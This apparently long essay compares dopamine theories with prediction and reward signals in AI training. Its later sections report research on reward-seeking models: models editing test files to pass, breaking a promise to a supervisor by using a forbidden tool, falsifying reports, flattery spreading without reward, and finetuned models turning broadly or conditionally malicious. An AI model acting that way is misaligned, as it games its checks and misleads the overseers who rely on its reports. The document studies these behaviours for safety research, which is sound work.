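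The problem is more serious because Schroeder treats desire as a natural kind. Pober describes Paul Griffiths's strict version of this approach, under which scientists should drop a term if it turns out to cover two different kinds, as "jade" covers two minerals. If desire is dopamine-driven learning, and dopamine drives two kinds of learning, scientists might have to drop the term "desire". Arpaly and Schroeder require only that a natural kind be useful for explanation, prediction and control. Reward learning could meet that standard even if dopamine also drives sensory learning.

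Reward-centric theories would have a bigger problem if reward prediction errors were just a special case of a general prediction error, as Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman propose. The more useful scientific category might then be learning from any surprise, including a change of key in a piece of music.

### One signal for knowledge and motivation

A better argument from dopamine would start from the idea that a single teaching signal serves both knowledge and motivation, without claiming that reward plays no part in forming values. If a circuit responds the same way to a dopamine burst whether reward or surprise caused it, surprises may sometimes make things attractive, and rewards may sometimes change what an animal knows. The weak form of reward-centric theory, in which prediction builds the world model and reward determines what to pursue, would then rely on a separation that the brain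 does not make.

Some evidence supports a shared signal. Sharpe and colleagues found that stimulating dopamine neurons taught rats about neutral sounds, and that rats would also press a lever to stimulate the same neurons.

A simple model shows what would happen if the brain did not distinguish the two kinds of error and updated the learned value of a tone using the sum of δ and the sensory prediction error. In the model, a siren follows the tone, and no reward follows either sound. The sensory error starts at 1 and halves with each pairing, and the learning rate is 0.5.

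| Pairing | Sensory error | δ | Total | V(tone) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 | 0.003 |

At first the tone gains learned value without any reward. As the siren becomes less surprising, δ removes that value, because the reward the tone now predicts never comes. After n pairings, V(tone) is n/2ⁿ. So when rats refuse to press a lever for a tone after 12 pairings, they may never have valued it, or they may have valued it earlier and then stopped.

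An experimenter could look for this temporary value by testing some rats after two pairings and others after twelve. Each group would need a comparison sound that the rats had heard equally often but that did not predict a siren, because a new sound may be attractive in itself.

Artificial stimulation already provides a stronger test because its effect does not fade as the siren becomes expected. If each burst adds an error of 1 to δ, V(tone) rises towards 1 and stays there. With a learning rate of 0.5, it is above 0.99 after eight bursts. Even with a learning rate of 0.02, it is above 0.99 after 280 bursts, the number that followed the flashing light in one of the experiments by Sharpe and colleagues. Yet the stimulated rats pressed no more for the light than the controls.

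The brain therefore seems able to separate the two kinds of learning, at least when the burst coincides with an event such as a siren. Different regions might use the same burst for different purposes, or the burst's effect might depend on which neurons in a region are already active. The separation is incomplete, because an odour or other cue can become valuable when stimulation alone follows it.

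An animal's motivation can also change after learning while its knowledge stays the same. When rats suddenly lacked sodium, they approached the lever that predicted very salty water, although they had learned nothing new about it. Even if one signal had trained both knowledge and motivation, the brain must have stored them separately enough for one to change without the other.

A shared signal would still make dopamine hard to interpret. A burst of dopamine activity in someone's midbrain would not show that anything rewarding had happened, and a drug that blocked dopamine might change what a person learned to expect, what they learned to want, or both.

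The idea that reward affects knowledge is more promising than the idea that surprise creates values. If Byrnes is right that people learn from reward which things to make predictions about, their world models should be most detailed where detail has led to reward. After walking down the same street, a birdwatcher might remember the swifts and a mechanic a car with a failing exhaust. But reward would then influence what people know as well as what they want, which would bring the weak form of reward-centric theory closer to the strong one.

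## Prediction and reward as training signals in AI

AI developers write the training rules, so they know which signal changes which connections, whereas neuroscientists have to infer from the behavior of rats and mice what dopamine teaches. Many AI systems learn from both prediction and reward, and some separate the two much more than others.

### The two update rules

What a neural network does depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. In self-supervised learning, the network learns to predict parts of its own input, without rewards or human labels. At each step, the training program computes a loss:

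prediction loss = −log p(next observation | past)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to what came next. A probability of 1 produces a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.6. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

Reinforcement learning often uses a rule called the policy gradient:

change in weights = α × advantage × ∇log π(action | state)

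α is the learning rate, and π (pi) is the probability that the network chooses the action in that state. ∇log π is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight increased. The advantage is how much better things went than expected, and the temporal-difference error δ is one estimate of it. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

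Suppose a small network has one input, a tone, which activates a single hidden unit. The hidden unit feeds two outputs, the probability that a siren comes next and the probability of going to a food port. The connections from the tone to the hidden unit and from the hidden unit to the siren output each have a weight of 1. The connection from the hidden unit to the port output has a weight of −1, so activating the hidden unit makes going to the port less likely. The logistic function converts each output's total input into a probability, giving 0.73 for the siren and 0.27 for going to the port.

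Suppose the siren does follow. In a separate trial, the agent goes to the port and does better than expected, with an advantage of 0.5. The two rules change the weights as follows, before multiplying by the learning rate:

| Update | Tone to hidden unit | Hidden unit to siren output | Hidden unit to port output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the siren follows | +0.27 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Reward: going to the port pays off | −0.37 | 0 | +0.37 |

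Neither rule changes the other's output connection, but both change the connection from the tone, in opposite directions. A more active hidden unit would improve the prediction of the siren and make the agent less likely to visit the port. So if the two rules share connections, learning about the world can change what an agent does, and reward can change what it predicts, even though the rules and outputs are separate.

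### A world model first, behaviour second

Dreamer agents keep the two kinds of learning fairly separate, by learning a world model through prediction and then practising inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a version called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. The training had three steps:

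1. The network learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. This step used no reward.
2. The researchers added outputs that predicted the player's actions and whether a task had earned a reward. The network continued to learn to predict frames.
3. They froze the main network and let the agent practise in sequences that the world model generated. Reinforcement learning changed only the outputs that chose actions and estimated learned value.

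The agent never played the real game during training. Across 1,000 one-hour test games, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 actions. A general vision-language model trained to imitate the same players made the pickaxe in 11 per cent.

Dreamer 4 learned mostly from video. Training it with mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video gave 85 per cent of the benefit of using all the records on one measure of its predictions, and the full benefit on another.

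This is close to the weak form of reward-centric theory. But prediction and reward are separated partly for convenience. Predicting rewards in the second step also trains the main network, and Hafner and colleagues found that training the whole network in the third step brought small further gains but took more computation.

### A model of what matters for reward

DeepMind's MuZero also plans with a learned model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its three training targets: the reward, the learned value and the moves recommended by a search through possible futures. None of these targets trains the model to predict what it will see or specifies what the next state should be, so its internal states can leave out anything that doesn't affect those three quantities.

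Ignoring details that don't affect the task can be sensible. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) showed this in a small grid world where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the 12 numbers describing each state had no effect on the task. Two world models had total prediction errors within 1 per cent of each other, but the agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the first and 37 per cent with the second. The first model's errors were about irrelevant details, while many of the second's were about things like the positions of the agent and the key.

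However, what counts as irrelevant depends on the task. When the researchers made a previously meaningless colour indicate which of two goals was safe, the ranking of some models reversed. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports a related weakness in MuZero, whose model had difficulty evaluating ways of playing that it had not encountered.

In sensory preconditioning, rats learn in 12 trials that a tone precedes a siren, even though no food is given. This would be hard for a learner trained only on MuZero's three targets: reward, value and policy. During these trials, every reward and every learned value is zero, and no action is better than another, so a model that treated the siren and silence as the same state would make no errors on any of the targets.

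Later agents of this type brought back some prediction as a training signal. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent called EfficientZero added a self-supervised target in 2021, and the agent in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) also learns to predict its next internal state.

An agent can learn more about its surroundings from many different rewards than from one. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with one goal, where the learned value of a square shows only its distance from the goal, so two squares at the same distance look alike. With enough goals in different places, each square has its own combination of distances, much as distances to several radio masts can locate a phone.

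Letcher and colleagues proved that an agent's learned values for enough goals determine a unique world model. They also recovered accurate models in practice, including one from a simulated robot arm trained on only four goals, all concerning the arm's position. A controller trained inside that model was still nearly optimal at reaching target speeds.

This gives some support to the strong form of reward-centric theory, but it doesn't show that the arm's own controller used the recovered model, since extracting the model required a separate algorithm. The result also wouldn't apply to the tone and the siren unless hearing a siren were one of the goals.

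### One network that predicts and acts

Language models first learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They are then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's preferences or on a program that checks answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in a later update, compares this sequence with the training of the agent Dreamer 4. The main difference is that a language model's world model and its policy are the same network.

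For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the two update rules have almost the same form. The prediction rule raises the probability of the next token in the training text. The policy gradient raises or lowers the probability of a token the model chose, by an amount that depends on the advantage. Ordinary text training is like a policy gradient in which the training text supplies every action and the advantage is always 1.

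Reinforcement learning can also draw on distinctions that a network learned from text. For *how s it going reinforcement learning in language models*, researchers at New York University trained models on a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, rewarding moves onto one emoji and punishing moves onto another. They found a direction in the network's activity that separated rewarded moves from punished ones, and activity along it was also higher for correct answers to maths questions than for wrong ones. Adding this direction to the activity of a model that had never seen the maze changed that model's sentiment and confidence. The effects also appeared when the researchers swapped the two emoji, so reward training seems to have used a distinction between good and bad that was already there.

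### Surprise as a reward

Prediction error can itself serve as a reward. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a curious agent that receives more reward the worse its world model predicts what happens next:

curiosity reward = distance between the predicted and the actual next state

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors encourages it to explore, but can also trap it in front of something it can't learn to predict. Suppose a television shows random static. The agent's prediction error stays at 0.8 however long it watches, whereas its error in a new corridor falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the second and 0.25 on the third as it learns the layout. From the second visit on, the television is more rewarding than the corridor.

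Schmidhuber's second proposal was to reward the fall in error after each update. The corridor would then give rewards of 0.5 and 0.25, and the television would give almost nothing on average. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) instead trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain after long training. The reward is the present error minus this estimate, so the television gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. In a grid world with both learnable and random events, this reward produced a more accurate world model sooner than three alternatives did.

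Curiosity-driven agents train their world model on its full, detailed error, and they also reduce that error to a single number to train behaviour. The rats in the experiments with neutral sounds showed almost the reverse pattern, because a simple burst of stimulation improved what they knew without making them willing to work for the cue. Curiosity methods are therefore a better model of an innate reward for surprising events, which a defender of the reward account might propose, than of the learning those experiments found.

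### Reward for a correct prediction

Reinforcement learning can also train prediction directly. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model reads part of a text, writes out its reasoning and then guesses how the text continues. The guess earns a reward of 1 if it matches the real continuation and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and the algorithm compares their rewards.

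The reward contains much less information than the ordinary prediction loss, which identifies the right token every time. If all eight guesses are wrong, they receive the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that position. Starting with a capable 14-billion-parameter model made this less wasteful.

The training text came from 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions. On the hardest tokens in a held-out set, the trained model's accuracy was 23.8 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for the original model using ordinary next-token prediction. On a separate set of questions with checkable answers, the score rose from 51.2 to 56.3. Ordinary prediction training on the same maths text lowered the original model's score to 10.7.

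A single-number reward can therefore improve prediction, which would be unexpected if the two signals were neatly divided. The reward may not have taught the model new facts, however. When the original model reasoned before guessing, it got only 1.4 per cent of the hardest tokens right, so much of the training probably taught it how to use reasoning for an unfamiliar task. The model had also acquired most of its knowledge from text before this training. Another method, *RLP* (2025), also adds a reward for reasoning before prediction, and can use almost any text.

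### Individual errors and a broadcast signal

Most neural networks use backpropagation to work out how each weight should change, whether the training signal is a prediction loss or a reward. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards through the network, calculating how much each connection contributed to the result. Letcher and colleagues give the update for an agent that learns values as the error, δ, multiplied by the gradient of the agent's estimate. Multiplying this single number by the gradient gives a separate correction for every weight.

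Dopamine spreads through a region and reaches many connections at once. Suppose that each connection in the tiny network instead changed in proportion to a broadcast signal of 0.5 and the activity at both of its ends. The tone and the hidden unit were both active when the agent went to the port, so the connection between them would strengthen. This would make the hidden unit more active, which would discourage visits to the port. Backpropagation weakens the same connection because it accounts for the −1 weight further along.

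A broadcast signal can still teach, but it has to rely on local activity to determine what changes. With this difference in mind, the accounts of dopamine match AI systems unevenly:

| Account of dopamine | Closest arrangement in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| One reward prediction error | Dreamer 4's third step | Backpropagation gives each trained weight its own correction |
| Several reward errors | The agents that Letcher and colleagues trained on several goals | Developers choose the goals |
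| Errors about any event | Dreamer 4's first step | The network can use far more separate errors than a small group of dopamine neurons could carry |
| A surprise signal that controls how much is learned | No close counterpart | See below |
| Action prediction error | Imitation training | The network copies other agents |

Reinforcement Pre-Training differs from the surprise signal in when its reward arrives and what it strengthens, although in both cases learning depends on a single number. The network receives a reward when its prediction is right, and the reward strengthens that prediction. In the rats, dopamine rises when a sound is unexpected, and it appears to strengthen the link to the sound that occurred.

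Dong and colleagues' method of choosing training data is a closer parallel to dopamine. They used a smaller model to find the tokens that were hard to predict and skipped the easy ones. This selection determines which tokens the model learns from, while the text determines the right answer. However, they made the selection before training, whereas a dopamine burst follows an event within moments.

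MuZero has a different parallel, in Byrnes's suggestion that people learn from reward what to make predictions about.

### Imitation and repetition

In the second step of Dreamer 4's training, the agent learns to imitate human players by reducing −log π(the player's action | state). For a choice between two actions, the resulting error is 1 minus the probability the network gave the player's action. If the player turned left and the network had given that action a probability of 0.27, the error is 0.73. An action prediction error, a − A, is also 0.73 if the prediction A was 0.27, and neither rule involves reward.

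The source of the actions matters because a network that only imitated its own choices would not systematically improve. If it turned left 27 per cent of the time and right 73 per cent, each left turn would raise its tendency to turn left by 0.73 and each right turn would lower it by 0.27, so the changes would cancel on average. Similarly, Greenstreet and colleagues' simulated learner stayed at chance without reward.

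Dreamer 4 avoids the problem because it copies people who already know how to play. The researchers limited the imitation to recordings in which a player completed one of the tasks, so success affected what the agent imitated even though the learning rule contained no reward. In Greenstreet and colleagues' account, a mouse's reward-trained system gives success this influence over what the mouse learns.

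Dreamer 4, however, imitates first and then improves through reward, while the mouse uses reward first and then comes to rely on repetition. During the last step, Dreamer 4 is also penalised for moving too far from the behaviour it imitated. The penalty is a little like a habit, because it favours familiar actions whether or not they still bring reward.

### "Dopamine neurons" in a language model

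*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" inside language models. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, and a neuron here is one position in that list.

The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to read these numbers and predict whether the model would solve a problem. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1 per cent of the positions as with all of them, and the researchers called those positions value neurons. Setting value neurons to zero, 1 per cent of the positions in one early layer at a time, cut a model's accuracy on a maths test from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent. Removing random positions instead had little effect on accuracy.

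The dopamine neurons are positions whose activity rises when a solution goes better than the model's value neurons predicted and falls when it goes worse. One of them peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake. Using a probe of these neurons to choose between possible next steps in a solution gave an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random.

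These results are good evidence that information about likely success is concentrated in a small part of the network. The signal is modest before the model begins its answer. The value neurons scored 0.67 on average at predicting success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while question length alone scored 0.62.

The name "reward subsystem" is misleading if it suggests that reward training built the subsystem. The researchers compared a model before reinforcement learning with two versions of it after reinforcement learning. When they kept only the top 1 per cent of positions, the overlap between the original and each trained version was about 28 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance. Learning to predict text may be enough to produce such neurons, since what comes next in a text often depends on whether an argument in it is going well.

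The name "dopamine neurons" is stronger than the evidence supports. Dopamine is a teaching signal, but a language model's weights don't change while it answers a question. During reinforcement learning, the training program computes the advantage outside the network, and Xu and colleagues did not show that the dopamine neurons play any part in changing weights. Zeroing the top 20 per cent of value neurons disrupted a dopamine neuron's activity, but zeroing 1 per cent was enough to ruin the model's reasoning, so this is weak evidence of a special connection between value and dopamine neurons. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the names refer to similar computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence.

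An earlier experiment produced evidence of something closer to a teaching signal. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 70B play a simple game in which it had to learn by trial and error which choices earned points. The model's weights stayed fixed, but its choices improved as the record of past attempts in its prompt grew. One feature of its internal activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, and the model learned the game less well when the researchers switched that feature off.

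Demircan and colleagues describe Llama as trained only to predict the next token. They gave it no reward, only long sequences of made-up names in which hidden rules determined which name could follow which. Llama learned the rules, and some features of its activity tracked the errors that a successor representation would make while learning them.

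## Where the goals of trained AI agents come from

A network can contain information about how well things are going without pursuing success. Llama 3 had learned only to predict text, yet part of its activity tracked an error signal like the one in reward learning. Researchers have to change an agent's circumstances or beliefs and see what it does next to find out what goals it has. A goal here is an outcome that the agent keeps working towards when its usual way of reaching it is blocked, whether as an end or as a means.

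### Competing accounts of how goals form

Some AI safety researchers expect training on reward to produce agents that seek reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the main reason in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's outputs. Suppose developers train a model on programming, tax returns and customer complaints. Working out what the grader checks helps with all three, whereas writing tidy code helps only with programming. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect long training to favour paying attention to the grader under almost any reward function. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the worry to similar motives, some of which it describes as at least as plausible as reward-seeking.

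Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", that training an agent on reward does not necessarily make it seek reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example based on the essay, in which a robot's network contains a rule that is roughly "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Reward for collecting trash would strengthen this rule. But reward isn't part of the rule, so a robot that followed it would keep grabbing trash after the rewards stopped.

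Another view is that much of an agent's character comes from predicting text, before it receives any reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes how a language model first learns to write like many different people. Developers then narrow this range to one assistant character, fixing some traits, such as helpfulness, more firmly than others, such as honesty. Reinforcement learning can still change the character considerably, because it strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving outcomes.

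On this view, the starting point matters because a model can be rewarded only for things it does. One consequence is that a tendency that is already common has more chances to earn reward, because it appears in more attempts. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer dynamics". *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining.

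These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a thought about the grader leads to a rewarded action, Turner's mechanism strengthens that thought, and the agent becomes more of a reward-seeker. The remaining disagreement is about how often such thoughts occur and how much reward they lead to.

In shard theory's example, a baby grows attached to juice partly because she knows nothing about the circuit that produces her reward. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so it already has the concept of a grader. This removes one reason to expect that the model will learn to value something other than reward.

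### How a trait spreads without being rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation for how training changes any trait that one can score from a model's answers:

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is an answer's score for the trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and ω (omega) is the factor by which an update changes the probability of that answer. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the answers with the trait are mostly the ones that became more likely. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how traits change from one generation to the next. (A second term covers traits measured inside the network, where an answer's score can itself change during training.)

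Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, and an update makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely:

| Answer | Probability before | ω | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Correct and plain | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong and flattering | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong and plain | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

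Flattery rises from 0.4 to 0.44, although the grader doesn't score it. If flattery had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, it would have stayed at 0.4. If the model had never flattered anyone, flattery could not have increased.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and only correct answers earned reward. The share of correct hints varied from 10 to 90 per cent across training runs. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

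The equation is true of any change in probabilities, whatever caused it, so this match shows only that researchers can estimate the covariance from a sample of answers. It doesn't explain why an update makes some answers more likely than others, which is what theories of goals disagree about.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

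An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice. In a simplified version, suppose that 1 per cent of attempts include such reasoning. These succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the others 50 per cent. If each round of training multiplies the share of each approach by its success rate, the odds that an attempt includes reasoning about reward grow 1.6-fold per round, and after ten rounds more than half of attempts include it. But if the ordinary approach reaches the same success rate after five rounds, the share of attempts that include it levels off at about 10 per cent.

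In the full model, the variety of environments matters because learning carries over between them. If reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills do, adding environments can make it prevail even if it is very rare at first.

Whether those conditions hold in real training is unknown, and the post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another objection was that reasoning about reward might add too little to the skills each task already requires to justify the extra reasoning.

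The post also doesn't address whether an agent behaves well. A commenter imagined an agent much like Silver and Sutton's fitness adviser. The agent might seize control of its own reward signal, but it might also threaten to kill the user for not exercising, which would be a disaster even though it wasn't seeking reward for itself. Or it might suggest good exercise routines, which the post's author agreed a reward-seeker could do too.

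### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues a high score and a model that pursues what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader by finetuning them (training them further) on invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that favoured one way of building a list in Python and users who preferred another. The documents for a second copy swapped these preferences. If both copies write code in the way the grader was described as favouring, the model is seeking reward in Højmark and colleagues' sense.

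The documents described what each party liked but never showed a model acting on it, so the models had no such behaviour to copy. The parties also needed opposite tastes, because when documents in early trials described only one party's taste, models tended to infer that the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training rather than to the method. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

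They then took four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They finetuned 36 models from each checkpoint to cover six pairs of parties, three matters of coding style and both directions of preference.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during the training run relative to that of each of the three other parties. The balance among those three changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more willing to obey whoever the documents mentioned. The trend was strong in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

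Another experiment used honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using the tool. The documents told one copy that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and told the other copy the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
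|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test that put the model under pressure to falsify reports showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint was also more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could make it look safer.

This is the best evidence so far that training on reward can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from a single run. The documents may also have changed more than beliefs about the grader. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, perhaps because they made the model think more about honesty in general. Comparing the two copies removes some of this effect, though not necessarily all.

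*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked well, since their own method took a lot of adjustment. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking in every model.

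Models' written reasoning gives a less complete picture. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents its grader internally. When Anthropic suppressed that representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model therefore had a representation of the grader that reward could strengthen, which Turner's mechanism requires to produce a reward-seeker.

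The experiments can't show whether o3 pursued approval as an end or as a means, because a model that pursued its grader's approval only to avoid being changed would produce the same results.

### What models learn from cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Redwood Research trained two models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to these models. On short tasks that offered two ways to build a list, the average pull of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

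The invented documents did not mention editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than one trick. The weaker effect in Kimi fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned reward-seeking less readily. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to another company's model.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models rewarded for overt cheating during training also misbehaved on prompts unlike those in training. The models might have learned to seek reward in general, or to act like the sort of assistant that cheats.

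A remedy called inoculation prompting helps to decide between these explanations. During training, developers tell the model in its prompt that cheating is allowed, so that cheating no longer conflicts with being a good assistant. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour. It is hard to see why permission would make this difference if reward strengthened only cheating or the pursuit of a high score. The result makes more sense if reward also strengthens the character that the cheating seemed to express.

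Reward may improve a model's character in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, at OpenAI, rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. OpenAI reports improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and says the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are hard to explain if reward creates only narrow habits. They don't show that the models came to care about fairness, though, because a reward-seeker that recognised the benchmarks as tests might also do well on them. Giving the models false beliefs about what their grader rewards would be a more demanding test.

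### Character learned without reward

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that language models could become broadly malicious through imitation alone. They finetuned models on examples in which a user asked for help with programming and the assistant wrote insecure code without warning them. The training used the same prediction rule as pretraining, with no reward. The models later praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

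Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such misbehaviour can remain hidden until something in the prompt resembles the training data. They finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model gave no misaligned answers, but when the question specified the maritime industry, 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip, but never to the same remark about a road trip.

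Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a larger effect, but ordinary questions rarely revealed it. Even when 90 per cent of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate was 25 per cent when the instructions told it to format its answers as a piece of Python text. With the same instructions and only 20 per cent insecure code, the rate was still 22.3 per cent. Training a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the problem either.

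Inoculation prompting had a similar lasting effect. It prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but the inoculating statement could bring it back in later conversations, as could statements of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works, or when they included written reasoning.

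Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts. In shard theory, such context dependence comes from reward. The fish recipes show that imitation can also produce it, so an agent's context dependence is not evidence that reward created its motives.

Training text can pass on a preference without stating it. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview about Owain Evans's research, a model taught to prefer owls produced apparently meaningless sequences of numbers, and a model trained on such sequences could pick up the preference. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after the researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them.

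Traits learned this way do not necessarily grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a persona or a belief, then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. The trait mostly faded or stayed the same. A companion post, *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, reports only 12 cases of growth in the 270 trials where the training text consisted of documents. This is roughly what one would expect from the Price equation. If nothing selects among a model's outputs, answers with the trait are no more likely to gain probability than answers without it. Reinforcement learning selects among outputs, so it can amplify a tendency that imitation would leave unchanged.

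All of these studies involve finetuning, usually on examples of how an assistant behaves, so they are weaker evidence about pretraining, where a model is trained on an enormous amount of text that is mostly not about assistants. The documents that Højmark and colleagues invented are closer to pretraining text, because they describe AI systems and the people around them without giving examples of what a model should do. These documents had a large effect on honesty, but the o3 checkpoints had already been through reinforcement learning, and the effect was much larger late in the run. The experiment shows that text about AI can redirect a trained model, but it doesn't show that the text would have given an untrained model the same motives.

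### Do predictions give beliefs and rewards give goals?

The weak form of reward-centric theory divides the work in this way. This division describes Dreamer 4 fairly well but language models less well.

The honesty experiment comes closest to fitting it. The documents changed what the models believed, and the late checkpoint behaved as though it had a stable goal that the new beliefs redirected. Suppose it wants only the grader's approval, which is worth 1. If it believes that breaking a promise wins approval 90 per cent of the time and keeping it 10 per cent of the time, breaking the promise is worth 0.9 and keeping it 0.1. If the documents reverse these probabilities, keeping the promise becomes the better choice, although the model wants exactly what it wanted before. (The rats that suddenly lacked sodium were the opposite case, because their beliefs about the lever stayed the same and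 the worth of salt changed.)

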